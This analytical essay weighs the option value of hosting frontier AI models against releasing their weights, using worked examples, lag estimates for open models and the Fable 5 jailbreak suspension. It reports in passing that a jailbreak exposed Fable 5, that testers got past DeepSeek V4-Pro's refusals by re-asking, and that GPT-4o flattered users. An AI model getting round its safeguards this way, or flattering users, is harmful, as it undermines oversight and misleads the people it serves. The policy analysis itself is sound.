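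Advance notice suits planned retirements but not emergencies. A developer that had to announce a jailbreak patch a week early would give attackers a week to use the jailbreak. It could instead announce the patch as it takes effect, which would cause no delay. Contracts can require months of notice for commercial decisions and no advance notice for serious dangers. The developer would then have an incentive to describe commercial decisions as safety measures, so the contract should also require it to give its reasons afterwards.

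A visible fallback, in which the user sees that a weaker model has answered, does not delay a block either, but it does give evaders useful feedback. This drawback is probably acceptable in most cases, because a determined evader can often detect a poor answer anyway by comparing it with another model's, while an honest user has no reason to check.

Vetting customers can help a developer restrict a model faster. If it already knows which customers defend hospitals or power grids, it can block a dangerous capability for everyone else without cutting them off. The return of Mythos 5 to selected infrastructure organisations, days before Fable 5 came back, followed this pattern. But small organisations may never apply or qualify, and approved accounts become more valuable to thieves.

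An appeal need not slow the developer, because a ban or block can take effect immediately and be appealed afterward, as bans are now. For Hugging Face, though, an appeal that took several days would have been useless. Defenders need a channel staffed around the clock, like the one Anthropic announced for jailbreak reports, and ideally a reviewer who did not make the original decision.

Customers can arrange a second supplier without the developer's cooperation. OpenMined cites a 2025 survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs in which 37% said they used five or more models. Having a second supplier also makes withdrawal less disruptive, so a developer may hesitate less before withdrawing a model. But software that chooses between models may send confidential material to the wrong company, and a user can avoid safeguards by picking the least restricted model. A second American supplier would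 also offer little protection against the US government, which asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 in the same month that it acted against Anthropic.

Escrow would give customers a stronger guarantee. Software buyers sometimes have a third party hold a program's source code and release it to them if the seller goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. An AI developer could deposit a model's weights on similar terms. Anthropic has promised to preserve its old weights, but no third party holds them for customers.

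Escrow would not delay an emergency shutdown if the third party released the weights only after a bankruptcy or an ordinary retirement. If it released them whenever the developer stopped serving the model, customers would receive the weights even when the developer had decided that nobody should use them. The agreement would therefore have to exclude safety withdrawals, and someone other than the developer would have to judge whether a withdrawal was really about safety.

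Every deposit would also create another copy that hackers could steal, and customers would still need servers to run it. A foreign customer who feared another order like the one in June would want the copy held outside the United States, but sending it there would be an export that the US government could forbid.

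## How much is revocability worth compared with releasing the weights?

Publishing a model's weights would spare users most of the problems that a hosted model can cause them. A developer needs a reason to keep the weights private despite those problems, and much of that reason is that it can still change course later. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to value this ability for forests and other things that people can destroy but not restore. Under their method, waiting is not always the better choice. For an AI model, the value of being able to change course depends mostly on how likely a hidden danger is, whether hosting would reveal it, and how soon misusers could get the same help elsewhere.

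### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered when to develop land whose value in its natural state is not yet known. Development is permanent, but an owner who preserves the land can still develop it later. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

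Henry proved that even planners who are indifferent to risk make irreversible choices too often if they compare the road's value with the average of the forest's possible values. They may know more next year, but the knowledge will be useless once the trees are gone. The average leaves out the expected gain from keeping a choice reversible while more information comes in, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value.

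Suppose a developer has finished a model and is comparing publishing its weights with hosting it over two periods. Publishing the weights would give users several benefits that hosting cannot. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from the UK AI Security Institute, mentions running a model privately, adapting it to a particular task, and building on a version that the provider cannot change or retire. Suppose these benefits are worth 10 units a period, and there is a 20% chance that a serious danger appears in the second period. If the weights are public by then, the danger does 80 units of damage. If the model is still hosted, the developer can patch or withdraw it in time to prevent any damage.

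| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 + 10 − 0.2 × 80 | 4 |
| Host for good | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| Host for one period, then publish if no danger has appeared | 0 + 0.8 × 10 | 8 |

A developer choosing only between publishing the weights now and hosting the model permanently would publish. Waiting is worth twice as much as publishing now, even though users go without the weights for the whole first period.

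Economists would put the quasi-option value in this example at either 8 or 4, depending on the definition. Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) compares waiting and learning with waiting and learning nothing. A developer that had learned nothing would face the same odds in the second period, when publishing is worth 10 − 16 = −6, so it would keep hosting and get 0. The difference is 8. Fisher and Hanemann describe this figure as a kind of imaginary tax on the irreversible choice, just large enough to correct someone who has forgotten that information will arrive. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, instead compares waiting and learning with the best choice open to someone who has to commit today. Here that choice is publishing now, worth 4, so the ability to wait adds 4.

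An irreversible step can still be the right one, as Fisher and Hanemann stress. If the chance of danger were 10%, publishing now would be worth 12 and waiting 9. The two choices are worth the same when the chance is about 14%. Publishing now would also be the better choice if the benefits of open weights were worth 14 a period, since it would then be worth 12 and waiting 11.2. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the greater risk at present is that government restrictions on open models would harm innovation and liberty. Someone who holds that view can accept the arithmetic and still favour immediate release, because they would value the benefits more highly.

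Nobody has measured the 10, the 80 or the 20% for a real model, and doing so may matter more than refining the method. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation, but much less than ordinary considerations did, such as the forests' value to the rest of the world.

### What hosting has to reveal

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, notes that waiting has value only if the decision maker learns something from it and can still choose afterwards. In the example above, a period of hosting always reveals the danger. Suppose instead that it reveals the danger with probability q, and that the developer releases the weights whenever it has seen nothing wrong.

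If the model is safe, the developer earns 10 in the second period, which contributes 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the expected value. If the model is dangerous and the danger was not found during hosting, the developer publishes and gets 10 − 80 = −70. The chance of this is 0.2 × (1 − q), so it contributes −14 × (1 − q). The two contributions add up to 14q − 6.

Waiting therefore beats publishing now, which is worth 4, only if q is above about 0.71. A developer that expects to miss more than about three dangers in ten would do better to publish immediately, because waiting gives up a full period of benefits for an unreliable test. If q is below about 0.43, publishing after the first period has a negative expected value even if no danger is found in that period.

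A developer that hosts a model may well miss many of the ways it could be misused, because the developer sees only how people misuse it with its safeguards on. The developer still needs a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

Some things may become known only after the weights are released. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, and give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. If taking an irreversible step is the only way to learn, the case for taking at least a small one is stronger. They thought most environmental questions were not like this, since biologists can study a forest's plants without cutting it down.

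A developer can learn about a model's dangers without releasing the weights, through laboratory tests, hosted use and other companies' open-weight models. But if it does release them, thousands of people experimenting with the weights will find good and bad uses that no laboratory had thought of. The developer could discover some of these uses first by publishing a smaller model of the same design, although the smaller model may lack the ability that worries people.

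Delay can also close off choices. The OECD makes this point about global warming, where waiting for better science avoids spending money that can't be recovered but allows irreversible warming. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, makes a similar argument about open weights. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5%. Software companies that have built on a Chinese model may not switch back when an American company finally releases its weights.

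Part of that downside is commercial and affects only American companies, but safety can also suffer. According to the Manhattan Institute, when the US government's testing centre, CAISI, tried common jailbreaks in 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. If a cautious American company withholds its weights, some users will build on a less well-protected model.

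### How much harm a reversal prevents

The example treats the danger as a single loss. In practice, most faults do their damage over time, and how much a developer can prevent depends on when it steps in. The expected harm that a reversal avoids is roughly

p × w × e × h × (min(T, L) − t)

where:

- p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw.
- w is the chance that the developer acts on it.
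- e is the share of the harm that the fix stops.
- h is the harm done each month.
- T is the number of months the harm would last if nobody intervened.
- L is the number of months until people can get the same harmful help from an open-weight model.
- t is the number of months from the start of the harm to the fix.

The expression min(T, L) is the smaller of T and L. Once misusers have a substitute, blocking the original model no longer prevents much, so only the months before then count as a benefit. If the fix comes after that point, the benefit counts as zero.

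Suppose a model has a 20% chance of a flaw that would cause 10 units of harm a month for a year, and the developer is certain to respond with a fix that stops 90% of the harm. If the fix takes half a month and no substitute ever appears, the developer avoids an expected 0.2 × 1 × 0.9 × 10 × 11.5 = 20.7 units of harm. If an open substitute arrives after four months, that falls to 6.3 units. If the substitute arrives after four months and the fix takes three months, it falls to 1.8.

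The speed of the fix therefore matters most when a substitute will soon be available. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days, but kept the March version as the default for more than four months. The assumption that a developer will certainly act is also generous, since OpenAI had reasons not to return to an even earlier version. Halving w would halve every result.

Speed makes no difference if a single answer, such as a complete attack plan, does all the harm, because T is then close to zero. The developer can still stop the next person from getting the plan, which is worth a great deal if many people would each have to exploit the flaw themselves, but very little if the first person posts the answer online.

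Substitutes matter only when people want the harmful answer. Someone whom ChatGPT reassured about stopping their medication probably wasn't looking for a chatbot that would do that, and is unlikely to seek out another once the fault is fixed. Some users did want GPT-4o's flattery back, but for most accidents L drops out of the calculation and the larger figure, 20.7, applies.

That figure overstates the advantage of hosting over publication because honest people who run a published model will also fix accidental flaws. Suppose that after two months, the operators who account for 70% of a published model's use have installed a correction. They avoid 0.7 × 1.8 × 10 = 12.6 units of harm, which reduces hosting's advantage to 8.1. With deliberate misuse, the people misusing the model don't install the correction, so hosting keeps its whole advantage until a substitute arrives after four months,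 which limits that advantage to 6.3. On these invented figures, hosting has a similar advantage for both kinds of flaw, though for different reasons.

### How soon does an open substitute arrive?

L is the quantity that researchers have come closest to measuring. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then checks how long ago the best closed models had the score that the best open-weight models have now. In October 2025, it put the average lag at three months. By late May 2026, it found an average lag of four months for the period since January, or 8 points on the index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

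The lag looks longer for hacking. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or working out what a program does, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because a model may stall when it can't hack past a step or when it loses track of a long plan.

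Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate, from 16 October 2026, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of hacking ability. Applying each estimate to the invented example shows how much depends on it:

| Estimate | Ability | Lag in months | Harm avoided if the fix takes half a month | Harm avoided if the fix takes three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 | 4.5 | 0 |
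| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 | 9.9–17.1 | 5.4–12.6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 | 6.3–11.7 | 1.8–7.2 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 | 9.9–11.7 | 5.4–7.2 |

These figures assume the misuse starts on the day the hosted model comes out. If it starts two months later and the lag is four months, only two months remain before the substitute arrives, and a quick fix avoids 2.7 units instead of 6.3.

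An average lag can also mislead in either direction. For example, open-weight models may take longer than average to match an unusually large advance. When Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, AISI saw some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. It warns that its estimate of the lag does not predict when open-weight models will match those jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that open-weight models still had not matched them by July. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. When the testers asked for working attacks on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, K3 never took full control of the target program, while the best models did so about half the time.

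A misuser may not need the best model, however. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, which the testers took as a sign that it could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself once it had a way in. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could exploit the delay between when developers of the Firefox browser publish the code of a security fix and when users receive it. From those published fixes, GLM-5.3 built working attacks for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A developer that blocked this kind of attack on a hosted model would prevent very little, because misusers could use GLM-5.3 instead.

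Substitutes can also be cheaper than the original. One full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far. The models' safeguards barely hindered AISI's testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusal by asking again.

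The lag also depends on what developers do. It is short partly because several Chinese companies publish their best models, and it would grow if they stopped. Competitors may also shorten it by distilling hosted models. The Manhattan Institute repeats a claim by the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, which Moonshot denies. A developer that succeeds in banning distillers therefore makes its other powers more valuable, because it delays the model that would replace its own.

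### Did anyone need Fable 5 for what it was suspended over?

All eight models that Anthropic tested could reproduce the only working demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. One of them was the open-weight Kimi K2.7, so anyone could have produced that demonstration without Fable 5 on the day the suspension began. If Anthropic is right, L in the formula was zero, and keeping Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks prevented no harm from the reported technique.

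That conclusion has some weak points. Reproducing a result is easier once someone has shown that there is something to find, and Anthropic's account does not describe how much guidance the other models got. Most of the eight were also hosted, so their developers could have blocked the technique too, and the open-weight model is the only one in which nobody can block it.

The government's best reply is that it was worried about more than the demonstration. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic calls better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public, and Anthropic found that the reported technique had not exposed them. But nobody could be sure of that on 12 June, and a broader jailbreak might have exposed them. No open-weight model could have provided the same abilities. CAISI judged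 that GLM-5.2, released that month, was probably the best open-weight model at hacking but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Whether a substitute exists therefore depends on the task. Older and cheaper models can do most of what a leading model can, so withdrawing the leading model over one of those tasks achieves little. The developer's control is worth the most for the few abilities that no other model has. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind and the leading companies release something better every few months, there will nearly always be a hosted model with abilities that no open-weight model has yet.

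The formula also treats any harm after a substitute arrives as unavoidable, which leaves out a benefit of those months. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best hosted models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. If they succeed, the substitute will cause less harm. This depends on defenders having access and using it, so over-strict safeguards on a hosted model can waste some of the time that hosting gains.

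### Is revocability the main benefit of hosting?

People who defend hosting usually name several benefits together. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) summarises Dario Amodei's view that developers who release weights lose the ability to revoke access, update safety guardrails or prevent misuse. AISI also names monitoring and control over who gets access. Neither ranks the benefits, but one could do so by imagining hosted models that each lack a different one.

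A hosted model that nobody could patch or withdraw, and whose user accounts nobody could close, would still have private weights, running classifiers and logs that staff could read. On its first day, it would be far safer than a model with public weights, because users could not remove its classifiers.

If a host could not patch its model or revoke access, the advantage of hosting over releasing the weights would not last. Once someone posted a universal jailbreak, it would work for everyone for as long as the model ran. Staff could see the misuse in their logs and warn the victims, but they could not stop it. People still could not fine-tune the model, and those who feared being identified might stay away. But for anyone who only wanted answers, the model would be nearly as permissive as one with released weights.

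A developer could also host a model without monitoring its use. It could still patch the model, withdraw it and ban users, but it would never see a conversation and would have to rely on others to report problems. Those powers would have been enough to deal with the faulty GPT-4o and Grok updates and the Fable 5 jailbreak, all of which outsiders noticed.

It would not have been enough for covert misuse. Anthropic found the Chinese state-sponsored hackers, the distillation networks and the platform for virologists in its own records, and the people behind them had good reason to keep quiet. Anthropic is already partly in this position with customers who have zero data retention.

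The comparison suggests that the benefits depend on each other. Monitoring shortens the time to a fix and makes the developer more likely to act. Patches work against hostile users because those users cannot remove the safeguards. The terms in the formula are multiplied together, so if any term is zero, the reversal avoids no harm. It therefore makes little sense to assign each one a percentage of the total.

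Which benefit matters most depends on whether the developer knows about the danger before release. If so, safeguards that users can't remove matter more than revocability, because they prevent the harm, while a reversal only cuts it short. If nobody foresaw the danger, the model was released without a safeguard against it, and the developer can only respond afterwards. Revocability is then the main benefit, provided that someone notices the danger in time. Revocability also keeps the original safeguards working as people find ways around them. For this, the developer relies far more on patches and bans than on withdrawing whole models.

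### How strong should the evidence be before anyone blocks a release?

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source website software Drupal, calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting open-weight releases, but he thinks governments should hardly ever block one. In *Responsibility follows control*, he first asks for clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other tools. He also asks for clear evidence that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger, since people might just get the model from another country or website. By catastrophic harm he means mass casualties or something on that scale, not fraud or ordinary product failures. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had crossed this line, though he believed one eventually would.

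Both questions are about substitutes, so the calculations can account for them. In the two-period example, the 80 units of damage should include only what this release adds. If another company's open model would have caused most of the damage anyway, the figure falls, and once it is below 60, publishing now beats waiting. A government that blocks a release without checking whether it would add any damage may give up the benefits without preventing any harm.

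The demand for clear evidence is harder to justify by the same reasoning. In the example, waiting was the better choice when the chance of danger was only 20%, which is not clear evidence. At 40%, publishing now has an expected value of −12 and waiting has one of 6, even though there is probably no danger. Information is most valuable while the evidence is unclear, and by the time the evidence is clear, the weights may have been public for months.

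The example leaves out reasons Buytaert has for a high bar. He worries that rules only the largest companies can satisfy will protect those companies from competition without making anyone safer. Axios reports that critics of OpenAI and Anthropic call this regulatory capture. Governments can also misjudge the evidence, and a company can't easily appeal against a ban on something it has never been allowed to release.

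Buytaert would rather put duties on whoever controls each step, much as governments set safety standards for cars, license drivers and penalise bars that serve drunk drivers. The model's developer would be responsible for testing and for the decision to release, the company building a product for what it allows the model to do there, and the user for deliberate misuse. This would probably prevent many accidents, such as an AI agent deleting a company's database. It offers much less protection against someone who runs a private copy to cause harm, which is the case where irreversibility matters most. Buytaert accepts this limit, since he would support blocking a release if product safeguards and usage rules could not prevent a serious danger in time.

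Much of the disagreement goes away if a delay requires less evidence than a ban. A ban gives up all the benefits of open weights, so it is reasonable to demand strong evidence for it, whereas a few weeks of testing gives up very little. A developer that decides to wait doesn't have to prove anything. The mandatory safety tests that Amodei wants would also delay releases without banning them in advance. Buytaert's second question still applies to his proposal, because a dangerous model from a country without such tests would be just as easy to download. Amodei concedes this in a view published by Anthropic, saying that testing would have to be global to be effective and include the Chinese government, which may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons.

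### Hosting first and publishing later

A developer can get some of the benefits of both choices by hosting a model for a while before publishing the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3. It opened the model to users on 16 July 2026 and had promised to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the hosted model in between and published their results on 23 July, while Moonshot could still have changed its plans.

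A trial as short as eleven days doesn't need to reveal much to be worthwhile. In the two-period example, waiting meant giving up a full period's benefit of 10 units, which is why hosting had to catch more than 71% of dangers. Suppose the developer instead hosts for only a tenth of a period and gives up 1 unit. Waiting is then worth 3 + 12.2q, where q is the share of dangers the trial catches, and it beats publishing now if q is above about 0.08, or one danger in twelve. This assumes the developer really would hold back the weights if the trial revealed a danger.

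But the trial has to be long enough to reveal the danger in question. The K3 tests could establish within days that the model was well behind the best models at hacking and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Even so, the tests were preliminary. Moonshot's hosting setup let the testers run only some of their tests, so their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability rested on a single set of tasks. A gradual harm like GPT-4o's sycophancy, or misuse by people who carefully hide it, would hardly show up in eleven days.

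It is also uncertain whether Moonshot would have withheld the weights. It had announced a date, its customers expected the weights, and publishing them is central to how it competes. If a company will publish regardless of the test results, hosting the model first has no option value, and the results can only help other people prepare.

The Manhattan Institute wants to make such releases routine for American companies. The leading companies are asking Congress for an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. Under the institute's proposal, companies that use the exemption would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after those versions passed independent risk evaluations. The schedule would let customers plan ahead, and the evaluations would add an outside assessment to the company's own.

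However, a release schedule conflicts with the reason for waiting, because waiting is valuable only if the company can still decide to withhold the weights. The independent evaluation formally preserves that option, but evaluators would be under pressure to approve the release if a refusal meant that the company lost its legal protection or that customers went without a model they had been promised. The proposal would need to make clear that a company loses nothing by failing the evaluation in good faith. The Manhattan Institute also admits that the target is narrow, since a model has to be good enough to win users from Chinese alternatives and still safe enough to publish.

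Another possible rule is to publish a model's weights once an equally capable model is already open. By then, publication adds little danger, although it also adds fewer benefits. A company that follows this rule can watch what people do with the other model's weights before deciding whether to release its own. The company that publishes first has no such example to learn from, and its release would add the most danger, so it would benefit most from hosting its model first.
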